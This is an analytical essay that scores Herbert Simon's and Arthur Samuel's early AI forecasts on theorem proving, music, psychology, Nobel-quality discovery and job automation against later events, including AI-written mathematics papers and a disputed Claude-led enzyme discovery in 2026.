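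On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published what it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error in one had undermined the other two, and revised fourteen more.

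Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. A Lean proof establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the theorem is new or important. People have to judge that, and they have barely begun. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

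Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to turn out correct or fixable, and some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed. Several other mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specialized or ran against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did the discovering as well as the proving, which bears directly on Simon's wording.

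Simon's forecast requires only one theorem, so many of the 722 manuscripts could fail without affecting his score. The ten August results already have complete Lean proofs. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture also partly meets the requirement that the computer discover the theorem, since it establishes the opposite of what Erdős had proposed. By all but the strictest standards, a computer had discovered and proved an important new theorem by the summer of 2026, a little under 69 years after the banquet.

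### Music of considerable aesthetic value

Simon's evidence on music was a listening test he ran himself. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had used the ILLIAC computer to compose the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet. Parts of it follow the rules of counterpoint (the combining of independent melodies) that musicians derive from the work of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina. The program generated notes at random and discarded those that broke the rules.

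Simon told Stewart that he had played records of the suite and of a later work, the *Computer Cantata*, to several professional musicians without saying what the pieces were, and that they had found the music "aesthetically interesting". He rejected Stewart's suggestion that a verdict on music was rather subjective, answering that he hadn't said it had to be great music, "so that passed my test".

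Hiding the composer's identity was sensible, because knowing that a machine had written the piece might have biased the musicians for or against it. The rest of the test was loose. Simon did not say how many musicians he asked or how he chose them. He mentioned no piece by a human composer for comparison, so we cannot know whether his listeners would have said the same of any unfamiliar modern quartet. They also gave their opinions directly to Simon as he played them the records, and may have called the music "interesting" out of politeness.

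Even a perfect test of this kind would have measured interest rather than aesthetic value. A critic can find an opera interesting and still think it a failure, but an opera with considerable aesthetic value has to be more than slightly good. For the published forecast to come true, critics also had to accept the music. Their judgments are public and other critics can dispute them in print, so a few private remarks to Simon don't show that this happened.

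The competent judge whom Simon cited in the address had already called the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting", the same words that Simon later gave as the musicians' verdict. If those words were the criterion, the forecast had come true before he made it. He must therefore have meant something more by "considerable aesthetic value".

Simon was right, though, to resist too high a standard. He told Stewart that people fall into a trap when they respond to a creative program by asking whether it can "do Mozart". Creativity has degrees, and if Mozart had never lived we would regard lesser composers as geniuses. The 1958 wording does not require a masterpiece. A quartet composed by a computer would have been enough if critics had reviewed it as they would a good new work by a minor composer, but Simon did not cite one that met this standard.

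By the end of the century, the composer David Cope had written software that produced new pieces in the style of Mozart and other earlier composers. Beeson claims that even professors of music cannot distinguish its output from Mozart, Beethoven and Bach, but he gives no figures from any listening test. If he is right, critics who admire Mozart would find it awkward to say the imitations have no value. They could still object that the program copied an existing style, and that inventing the style was most of Mozart's achievement.

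Beeson thinks Simon's own criterion for music "was met much earlier" than Cope, and finds it interesting that Simon set a lower standard for music than for chess or mathematics. But Beeson gives the criterion as "aesthetically satisfying", a phrase that does not appear in the published forecast. This third version is stronger than the one Simon gave Stewart and weaker than the original.

### Most theories in psychology

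The psychology forecast sounds odd today because it treats a computer program as a kind of theory. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that a theory of problem solving should predict how a person will perform on a given task and explain which processes the person uses and what mechanisms carry them out. A program that simulates the person can do all of this. A psychologist can run it on a problem and compare its steps with what a human subject says while thinking aloud, and any step that doesn't match counts against the theory.

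Under the forecast, a psychological theory could also consist of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". A theory in ordinary prose would therefore count if it described the mind as carrying out something like a program. For example, a psychologist might write that people look for the action that most reduces the difference between their situation and their goal. That sentence would count because it describes the General Problem Solver, even though it gives none of the program's instructions.

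The end of the sentence limits which theories count towards the psychology forecast, but the extract in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) stops at "qualitative statements". Without that ending, the forecast could hardly fail, because nearly every theory in psychology consists of qualitative statements, as was already true long before computers.

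The word "most" makes the forecast much harder to fulfil than it looks. Suppose psychologists had 200 theories in 1957 and added 10 a year. By 1967 there would be 300, and even if every new theory took the form of a program, programs would make up only a third of the total. For programs to be the majority, psychologists would also have had to abandon more than 100 of the old theories or rewrite some of them as programs. The forecast is more reasonable if it concerns only new theories, but it would still have to cover personality, mental illness, child development and social behaviour as well as problem solving.

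Simon tried to bring this about. Newell and Simon (1958), in *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, reported on a summer institute they ran at RAND in Santa Monica to train researchers in the method. The Ford Foundation paid for it, and participants could use RAND's Johnniac computer. But even at Carnegie, the existing programs did not fit every kind of thinking. Walter Reitman, a member of the research group, studied how a composer works. According to *On fugues and functionalism* (2020), Reitman thought this work exposed the limits of the General Problem Solver, and it led to a different program called Argus. Reitman still wrote his theory as a program, as Simon had forecast, but he needed a new one because Simon's did not explain what the composer did.

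Eighteen years after the address, Newell and Simon won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The citation, which appears in Newell and Simon (1976), credits them with detailed theories of human problem solving, verbal learning and inductive behaviour, all implemented as programs. This is an impressive record for two people, but it covers only three topics in psychology, a very large subject. By 1994 Simon could also cite PARRY, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's model of a paranoid patient, which gave angry replies or stopped responding when a conversation touched on certain subjects. He conceded to Stewart that simulations of emotion had been much cruder than simulations of thinking.

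None of this comes close to showing that most theories in psychology were programs, and Simon more or less said so. His evidence in 1994 was that the General Problem Solver was widely accepted by psychologists, "as are a number of others", but a number of theories is not a majority. He dismissed the word "most" as a quibble, yet the sentence was a forecast only because of that word. Some theories in psychology were already programs in 1957, when Simon told his audience that he and his colleagues were using the Logic Theorist to predict how people solve problems.

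In 1997, Sullivan found the forecast hard to assess because psychology is so diverse, but he thought computer models of thought were certainly influential by then. That influence is the best argument for judging the forecast leniently. Psychologists who study memory, attention and reasoning now routinely describe the mind as storing, retrieving and processing information, and a generous judge could count these descriptions as statements about programs. But in social, clinical and personality psychology, most theories are still verbal accounts of motives, traits and relationships, with no reference to programs.

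### Strict and lenient verdicts

| Forecast | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | On time: SAM's Lemma in 1966, delay ratio 0.9 | Late: 2026, delay ratio about 6.9 |
| Music | True before Simon made the forecast, so there is nothing to score | Missed the 1967 date; too vague to score after that |
| Psychology | True of research on thinking, at no clear date | Unresolved, with a delay ratio above 6.8 |

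The fairest date for the theorem forecast is 1996, between the two in the table. The lenient reading depends on treating a small result about lattices as important, and the strict one requires the machine to come up with the statement as well as the proof. Mathematicians give full credit to a person who proves somebody else's conjecture, and by that standard the Robbins proof of 1996 fulfils the forecast. Its ratio is 3.9, almost the same as for chess.

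The music prediction has no such date, because Simon did not say which critics had to approve or how many. If Beeson's account of Cope's program is right and skilful imitation counts, the ratio would be about 4. The strict reading of the psychology forecast is the natural one, since "most theories in psychology" can only mean more than half, and the forecast remains unfulfilled.

On the strict readings, none of the four 1957 predictions came true by 1967. Simon could call them highly successful in 1998 because one computer had by then beaten the chess champion and another had proved the Robbins conjecture, both of which many people had thought impossible. The predictions hold up well as descriptions of what computers would eventually do, but he had put "within ten years" in every one, and he told Rapaport that he would do the same again.

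## The Nobel Prize prediction attributed to Simon

No record has turned up of Simon predicting that a computer would win a Nobel Prize. People asked him about his forecasts for decades and kept returning to the ones from 1957. Staples reported in *Computer Intelligence* (1983) that Simon told a Carnegie Mellon business club in New York that year that he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. He gave no date and mentioned no prize. In *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas*, Turkle (1991) reviewed his memoir and quoted the 1957 address, and a short interview printed with the review returned to the address's chess prediction.

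Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, knew Simon well in the 1970s. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), she asks what drove him to "such farfetched stuff", citing his four predictions of 1957 and his 1965 statement that machines would be doing any human job within twenty years.

The closest Simon came to this prediction was in his 1994 interview with Stewart, who asked whether a program could have come up with bounded rationality, the theory that helped win Simon the economics prize. It holds that people have too little information and brainpower to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. "In principle, yes," Simon answered, testily by Stewart's account, though he added that he did not know how to write that program "this month". Simon therefore believed that a machine could in principle do the kind of work that had won him a Nobel Prize,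 but he gave no date, so this was not a forecast. Neither man mentioned an earlier prediction that a computer would win the prize, although this would have been an obvious time to do so.

That silence makes a published forecast unlikely, since an interviewer who knew of one would probably have brought it up instead of chess. But Simon could easily have made the prediction in conversation without anyone writing it down. McCorduck recalls that he liked to ask people whether computers that shared human values should be allowed to replace humans, and that the question once nearly got him thrown out of a dinner party at Yale. A remark about a computer winning a Nobel Prize might be recorded in his memoir, *Models of My Life*, in the histories of AI by McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, or in his papers at Carnegie Mellon. For now the attribution is unsupported, but it has not been shown to be false.

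How the story arose is a matter of conjecture. Simon won a Nobel Prize and predicted that a computer would be chess champion, and a careless retelling could have turned this into a prediction that a computer would win the prize. He also shared the 1975 Turing Award, which people sometimes call the Nobel Prize of computing, as Conversable Economist notes, and that name could have caused the confusion. Or somebody may have inferred the prediction from his 1965 statement, since a machine that can do any human job can do a prizewinning scientist's. No document shows that any of this happened.

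Nobody can score the prediction without its exact wording or a date. It is still a useful case because Simon spent years on the underlying question of whether a machine can make a scientific discovery.

### How BACON found Kepler's third law

Well before he had a program that did science, Simon claimed that machines could discover things. According to Turkle, he wrote to Bertrand Russell in October 1956 that the Logic Theorist's proofs had involved "genuine 'discovery'". In 1958 he, Newell and Shaw proposed that creative thinking uses the same processes as ordinary problem solving. On this view, creative people differ from others mainly in taking on vaguer problems and persisting longer.

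BACON, a program named after Francis Bacon, was a test of that idea. Simon and his colleagues began work on it in the 1970s. They gave it measurements, and it searched for a law that connected them. Thagard's *Computerized Creativity* lists the laws that BACON and its sister programs rediscovered, including those of Boyle, Ohm, Coulomb and Snell.

BACON's best-known success was rediscovering Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit it. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) explains the rules of thumb that guided the search. BACON looks for a quantity that stays constant. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. When the result isn't constant, BACON keeps it as a new quantity and treats it like the original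 measurements.

*D* is the distance and *P* is the period. The table shows these rules applied to modern figures for the six planets Kepler knew, with distances in multiples of the Earth's and periods in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.39 | 0.24 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
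| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

1. *D* and *P* rise together, so BACON divides one by the other. The ratio *D*/*P* falls steadily from Mercury to Saturn, so it is not the constant.
2. *D* rises while *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies them and gets *D*²/*P*. This rises.
3. *D*²/*P* rises while *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies these two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet.

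Under Kepler's third law, the cube of a planet's distance from the sun is proportional to the square of its period. Simon told Stewart that Kepler had needed ten years to find the law and that BACON found it "in three tries". In 1983 he had put BACON's time at about 59 seconds.

BACON could also introduce quantities that were not in its data. If you mix equal amounts of hot and cold water, the result is halfway between the two starting temperatures. But 100 grams of mercury at 80°C and 100 grams of water at 20°C end up at about 22°C, nowhere near the midpoint of 50. In about 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black explained results like this by giving each substance a number of its own, its specific heat. If *m* is the mass of each liquid, *t* its starting temperature and *c* its specific heat, then

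final temperature = (*c*₁*m*₁*t*₁ + *c*₂*m*₂*t*₂) ÷ (*c*₁*m*₁ + *c*₂*m*₂)

BACON reached this formula by changing one variable at a time. It worked out how the final temperature depended on the starting temperatures and then on the masses. When the pattern failed for a different liquid, it assigned each liquid a new number, its specific heat. Simon thought results like these ruled out "these genius theories" of discovery.

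However, BACON's programmers had already chosen the relevant data, which they knew contained a simple law. Kepler had to decide for himself that distances and periods were worth comparing.

BACON could have handled more columns of numbers. Ten measurements of each planet would make 45 possible pairs, which BACON could have tried in 45 minutes at a minute each. Knowing what to measure, or building something that can measure it, is much harder. Bradshaw and colleagues accepted this limit and said that they were concerned mainly with discovery that "starts with given data". Their own account of Ohm's law shows how much this leaves out. Ohm needed a steady electric current, which Volta's cell and Seebeck's thermopile made possible, and an instrument to measure it, which Ampère invented. After that, they wrote, finding the law was "a straightforward task", and if they were right, that task is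 the part BACON reproduced.

Simon's group also replied, reasonably, that human discoverers often work from other people's data. Black found his figures in a standard chemistry textbook, and the experiment behind them was at least 25 years old. In 1884 Johann Balmer, a Swiss geometry teacher, heard a lecture that mentioned the four known lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. He found a formula that fitted all four and correctly predicted more. Both men get credit for their discoveries even though others did the measuring, and it would be unfair to judge a machine more strictly. But Black and Balmer picked their problems from everything they had read and heard, without knowing whether there was a law to find, whereas Simon's group tested BACON mostly on data in which a scientist had already found one.

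King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives BACON about the right amount of credit. He thinks it mattered because it broke part of the discovery process into steps a machine could carry out, not because of the laws it rediscovered.

King's group later built Adam, a laboratory robot that studied yeast genes and gathered its own data. It kept track of several competing hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King, who is not a neutral judge, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. People still chose the subject and supplied the background biology, but Adam did much more of the work than BACON.

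### What it would take for a computer to win

The prediction attributed to Simon, that a computer will win a Nobel Prize, could mean that a committee names a machine as the laureate, honours a discovery made by a machine, or honours the people who built an AI system.

A machine can't win a Nobel Prize under the present rules. The Nobel Foundation's statutes allow at most three people to share a prize and let each awarding body decide whether an institution may receive one. CityNews' *A list of this year’s Nobel Prize winners* (2026) describes the recipients as an individual, a small group or an organization. Only the peace prize has gone to organizations. Because a computer is neither a person nor an institution, a committee that wanted to choose one would need to change the rules or interpret them very loosely. Simon's chess forecast made an exception for rules that exclude machines, but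 the Nobel prediction, as people repeat it, does not, so taken literally it is largely a forecast of what Scandinavian committees will decide.

Researchers won Nobel Prizes for building AI in October 2024. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the physics prize for their work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. The next day, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received half of the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Computational Complexity's *Computing and the Nobels* (2024) notes that Hinton became only the second person, after Simon, to win both a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize.

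Not everyone agreed that neural networks were physics. Computational Complexity quotes a podcast speaker who attributes the award to "a little bit of creative accounting" by the Swedish academy, and argues that the committees felt obliged to honour computing even if that meant stretching their categories. If so, they may stretch them again, though accepting a new kind of laureate would be a much bigger step than accepting a new subject as physics.

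AlphaFold comes closest to being a case where the prize honoured a machine's discovery as well as the people who built the machine. Its public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, far more than the prizewinners could have checked. But the committee rewarded the prediction method, not any particular structure that AlphaFold predicted. King also argues that prediction alone does not make a system an autonomous scientist. People usually define the problem, select the training data and decide what counts as success, which was also the objection to BACON, a far less useful program.

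As of the 2026 awards, no Nobel Prize has gone to a discovery made by a machine. According to NDTV's *Nobel Prize 2026* (2026), the physics prize went to Francis Halzen for the IceCube detector and its discovery of high-energy neutrinos from space. The medicine prize was for controlling brain cells with light, and the chemistry prize for work on mirror-image molecules. The literature, peace and economics prizes were also unrelated to AI.

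These awards also show how long a committee can take. Halzen had his idea in the 1980s, the detector was complete in 2011, and he won in 2026. Simon developed bounded rationality in the 1940s and won in 1978. The prize for AlphaFold came unusually quickly, three years after its main paper appeared in 2021. If a machine made a discovery this year that deserved a Nobel Prize, the award might come in 2029 or in the 2060s. A forecast about the prize is therefore partly a forecast about that wait, and its delay ratio would be a poor measure of how fast the machines had improved.

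The Japanese systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop, by 2050, AI systems that can automate discoveries of Nobel quality. It does not require an actual prize, so there is no need to wait for one to be awarded. The challenge is a goal rather than a forecast, so missing it would not show that anyone was mistaken. King came closer to making a forecast in August 2026, when he wrote that progress was "ahead of schedule" and described what would follow "when we succeed". He thinks machines can already perform the separate parts of scientific work and that the remaining problem is to combine them.

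"Nobel quality" is hard to judge. A panel that assesses a result as soon as it appears will be guessing at its importance, but waiting to see what other scientists make of it brings back the delay. King says that people are still better than machines at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. Nobel committees are supposed to reward importance, so his view implies that machines are weak at the skill that matters most here.

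### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "Claude-led discovery". Its biology laboratory had found an unusual pattern in viral DNA, which the company described as a new enzyme system. The pattern resembles the bacterial system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing tool whose inventors won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Shares in gene-editing companies fell after the announcement.

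Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search an enormous database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The company says 950 AI agents, each able to plan and carry out tasks by itself, searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes. After the list had shrunk to the twenty most promising, one agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

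By this account, Claude did much more than BACON. Simon's group gave BACON two columns of numbers they knew were related. Anthropic's biologists gave Claude a database and asked for something "interesting", so the agents had to work out which of thousands of enzymes deserved a closer look. People still chose the type of enzyme, and other people had collected the DNA.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said he had made the finding first. He told CNN that his unpublished research, in which he had used Claude extensively, described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with the model. Anthropic disputes his account.

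The resemblance between the two findings isn't enough to establish whether Claude had absorbed Mestre's results. Both groups were studying the same viruses' DNA, which contains a real pattern, so their findings would match even if it had not. A shared mistake, or the same arbitrary choice about where the pattern begins, would be better evidence, because two independent searches are unlikely to have either in common. Anthropic's records of what its agents read and what data went into the model's training would be better still.

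BACON did not have this problem, because its programmers could list every number they had given it and every rule it followed. When they said it had found Kepler's law from the data, anyone with the program could check. Nobody can inspect Claude that way. King says machines that do science need "complete provenance", a full record of where each result came from, and the enzyme dispute is a good reason to require one.

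Claude may also have discovered less than the announcement suggested. Anthropic's researchers have not established what the viral sequences do and have not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were very interesting but "don't demonstrate gene editing". Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing", which suggests a lead worth following up rather than a working tool like the one that earned its makers the CRISPR prize.

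If the enzymes do turn out to edit genes, a Nobel committee could award the prize to up to three people. It could consider Mestre, the biologists who wrote the prompt, the engineers who trained Claude, and whoever works out what the enzymes are for. Claude would not be eligible, even if it did make the discovery.

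## Simon's and Samuel's twenty-year forecasts for the mid-1980s

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He reprinted the sentence in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which is probably why McCorduck dates it to 1965. It is one of the most quoted early AI forecasts, and people usually quote it alone.

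Simon contrasted his famous sentence, which begins with "Technologically", with the next one, which begins with "Economically". Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for a grantmaker, the Open Philanthropy Project, reproduces the whole passage. In the second sentence, Simon predicted that people would keep their greatest advantage over machines in jobs that dealt flexibly with rough surroundings. He expected them to go on doing some manual work, operating machines such as earthmovers, solving some problems that had no set procedure, and serving other people face to face. Somewhat fewer of them would do an organization's daily work, and somewhat more would maintain the system that did it. Simon based these conclusions on "some armchair analysis" that he said he had no time to set out.

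So he made two forecasts, one about what machines would be able to do by 1980 and one about which jobs people would still hold. The second could come true even if the first did not.

### Comparative advantage in an office

Simon based his forecast about jobs on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which a task should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if somebody else is better at it outright. He applied the principle to computers in "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", a 1960 essay about the business world of 1985. Langlois (2002) quotes his illustration in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, Simon expected offices to employ proportionally fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

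To see why, suppose a person can either do one page of bookkeeping or type one letter from dictation in an hour. By Simon's figures, a computer can do 1,000 pages or type 100 letters in that time. An office with one computer and 100 people needs 100 letters an hour and can get them in two ways.

| Who types the letters | Who keeps the books | Letters per hour | Pages per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer | The people | 100 | 100 |
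| The people | The computer | 100 | 1,000 |

The computer is far better at both jobs, yet the office gets ten times as much bookkeeping done if people type the letters. The computer could do ten pages of bookkeeping in the time it takes to type a letter, whereas a person who types a letter gives up only one page.

People still have plenty to do in this office, even though it has no tasks that only people can do. Summaries of the principle sometimes get this wrong. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, which cites Simon's 1965 book, concludes that people will end up in tasks "which can only be done by people".

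The price of renting a computer would limit a stenographer's pay. If the office could rent a second computer for $200 an hour, it would not pay a stenographer more than $2, because the computer would type a hundred letters in the time that the stenographer took to type one. According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), Simon's 1965 book also contains a separate result, that new technology won't lower every worker's wages and should raise the average if machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods. The average could rise even if stenographers' pay fell.

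Muehlhauser thinks the full passage makes the "any work" forecast less extreme than it sounds. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in many areas, so Muehlhauser isn't sure Simon was talking about human-level AI. But people could keep an advantage even if machines reached human level. In the office example, people have a comparative advantage in typing although the computer is better at everything, so Simon could consistently expect people to keep their jobs and machines to be able to do all of them.

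Other sentences suggest that he did believe it. In "The Corporation" he wrote that within "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". A better defence is that he may have meant a different machine for each job, rather than one machine that can do every job, but even this weaker claim was far from true in 1980.

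### What happened to the two forecasts

Simon supplied some of the best evidence that machines had missed the deadline. In the 1983 talk in New York that Staples reported, three years after the deadline, he said that building a machine able to look around a room and see that there were people in it was still at or beyond the frontier of robotics. Robots also needed better hands, "so that every time they pick up an egg they don't break it". Machines with these limitations couldn't do the work of a cook or a night watchman.

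No machine, or collection of machines, can do every human job in 2026 either, so the forecast is unresolved. Its delay ratio is already 3.3 (66 years elapsed ÷ 20 years forecast).

Simon had been bolder still about thinking. He wrote in "The Corporation" that machines would soon duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information, and that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". Langlois points out that this did not happen in the 1970s. Simon added that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". But he expected machines to be capable of every job in an organization in well under twenty-five years, so by "much further" he can have meant little more than ten or fifteen years beyond that first decade.

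His forecast about jobs did much better. Langlois, an economist, says the predictions in the essay "hold up remarkably well". Levy and Murnane (2018), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, call a 1960 essay of Simon's "remarkably prescient". They discovered it only after largely finishing their own research on computers and work, and had reached many of the same ideas independently. They report that many well-paid manual and clerical jobs in the United States had gone to computers or to workers abroad since 1960, while jobs that involved solving unstructured problems had multiplied. Personal care, food preparation and cleaning were still easy for people and hard for computers.

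That is close to what Simon expected, though his argument about machines doesn't explain the jobs that went abroad. He was also right partly for the wrong reason. He thought people would still drive earthmovers because machines, though able to do it, would be more useful elsewhere. People actually kept the job because no machine could do it.

Simon still deserves credit for predicting that machines would take over thinking faster than manual work. By 1960 they had taken over a good deal of simple, repetitive manual work and almost no thinking, so extrapolating from that record would have led to the opposite forecast.

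### The professor and the bulldozer operator

In 1983 Simon said one of the big lessons of AI's first 27 years was that it was "much easier to automate a college professor or a businessman" than a bulldozer operator. He expected computers to spread much faster in white-collar and executive work than in blue-collar work, and thought people had somewhat oversold robotics, at least for the short run.

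Nobody had automated a professor's job by then. Simon's examples were programs such as Caduceus, which suggested diagnoses in internal medicine. He recommended it to doctors as a consultant on difficult cases, not as a replacement. But his remark about the bulldozer operator only compares how hard two jobs are to automate, so it could be right even if neither could be automated yet.

Simon explained that engineers can fit a machine to its surroundings by making the machine flexible or by making the surroundings simple. Langlois illustrates the second approach with the railway. Explorers crossed the American continent on foot, but a locomotive could follow them only after somebody had laid track. Simon told his audience that most mechanization had relied on simplifying the surroundings, and that a robot that needed a smooth floor was useless where nobody could provide one. Bulldozers have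 to work on rough ground in order to smooth it.

Langlois also gives an evolutionary reason. Our ancestors needed to recognize objects, grasp tools and move over uneven ground, and evolution equipped them to do these things without noticing the difficulty. So picking an egg out of a refrigerator seems simple to us, though it is very hard for a robot arm. Evolution did not prepare us for bookkeeping, so we notice how hard it is.

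Chess showed the gap between computers' reasoning and robots' physical skills. Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that Carnegie Mellon had recently produced two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level if someone typed in their opponents' moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable. Earlier programs had reasoned about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec (2003) suggested in *Robots, After All* that computers might soon handle most of people's information needs but still not clean the floors or take out the garbage.

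The ranking has held up in 2026. AI systems have done part of a professor's job by disproving a conjecture of Erdős's and writing hundreds of mathematics papers, and the agents that searched viral DNA for Anthropic did part of a biologist's. Professors are not fully automated, because people still check the results, choose many of the problems and teach the students. But machines have taken over much less of the work of cleaning buildings and driving bulldozers, most of which people still do. Driverless taxis, which carry passengers in some cities, are a partial exception, helped by roads that people have already levelled and marked for vehicles.

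Recent AI fits Simon's forecast better than Langlois's. Langlois argued in 2002 that it would still make economic sense to build "idiots-savants", machines that do a narrow range of things very well. Claude, the model in the enzyme dispute, is a general-purpose program that people also use for writing, programming and office work. Simon's expectation that machines would be able to do almost any kind of thinking now looks more accurate than it did when Langlois defended him.

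### Samuel's forecasts for 1984

In 1964 Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned, published "The Banishment of Paper Work", a set of predictions for 1984. He reviewed them at the age of 81 in an address to AI researchers, *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983).

Samuel was a moderate by the standards of the 1960s. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article for Fortune, Burck (1964) placed him close to the centre of the field and discussed Simon and Newell under the heading "The optimistic extremists". Simon still stood by his chess prediction, which had three years left. Samuel thought a reasonable copy of the human brain was about as likely to be built as every American was to have a heart attack on the same night. Yet he also told Fortune that machines that learned from experience would be common in relatively few years. He said that in twenty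 years or so, businessmen might discuss their problems with computers almost as they did with other employees.

In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, a draft from April 1983, Samuel reviewed his forecasts. He called his record on computers "pretty good" but said he had "completely missed the mark" on artificial intelligence. The table gives his main forecasts and what he thought of them.

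| Forecast for 1984 | Samuel's view in 1983 |
|---|---|
| Computers 100 to 1,000 times as fast | Came true |
| Computers a hundredth of the size and much cheaper | Came true, with prices down by a factor of about 1,000 |
| Small personal computers that also serve as terminals for large central ones | Came true |
| All the world's accounting done by computer | Came true |
| Highly developed automatic control of industrial processes | Came true |
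| Computers that learn from experience | Wrong |
| Computers that converse freely with people | Wrong |
| Automatic translation of telephone calls | Wrong |
| Libraries of books surviving only as a few museums | Less likely than he had thought, even by 2000 |

Samuel was reviewing his own forecasts, and he judged some of them generously. "All the accounting work of the world" must include the paper ledger of every small shop, so on a strict reading the accounting forecast was false in 1984. He also mentioned only a few of his specific predictions about computers, and said in the April draft that most had come true without listing those that had not. We therefore can't tell from his review what share of the whole article was right.

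He was much stricter about AI, where he had predicted that "two rather basic problems", machine learning and conversation between people and computers, would be solved. He admitted that one could quibble over what counts as solving a problem. He had meant that ignorance would no longer prevent people from putting learning and conversation to practical use, and he said the field was still some distance from that goal. If ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, counts as a computer that converses freely, conversation took 58 years instead of 20, a delay ratio of 2.9.

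Samuel predicted that a caller would be able to dial anywhere in the world and talk to someone who spoke another language, with a slight delay to allow for differences in word order. He acknowledged that this might be too expensive for general use, and he expected a gradual drift toward a universal language to reduce the need for it. In 1983 he said that such a system would be technically feasible "if we only knew how". Software can now translate spoken conversations between many languages, so this forecast came true decades late.

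The forecast about libraries failed for a different reason. Samuel predicted the technology reasonably well but overlooked what readers would want. He had expected the volume of books to force people to store them in a more compact form, and he still thought that most knowledge would eventually become machine-readable. But after years with a terminal in his office and another in his study, he found printed books "very comforting" and suspected that other people did too.

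### The pocket computer and other forecasts for 2000

Samuel ended his address by predicting that people in 2000 would own two kinds of small computer. One would stay at home, usually switched on, and would receive messages, handle pictures as well as text, make video calls and print the morning paper. The other would fit in a pocket and communicate by radio with the owner's home or office computer. It would also serve as a telephone, though most people would do without video because the equipment would still be bulky.

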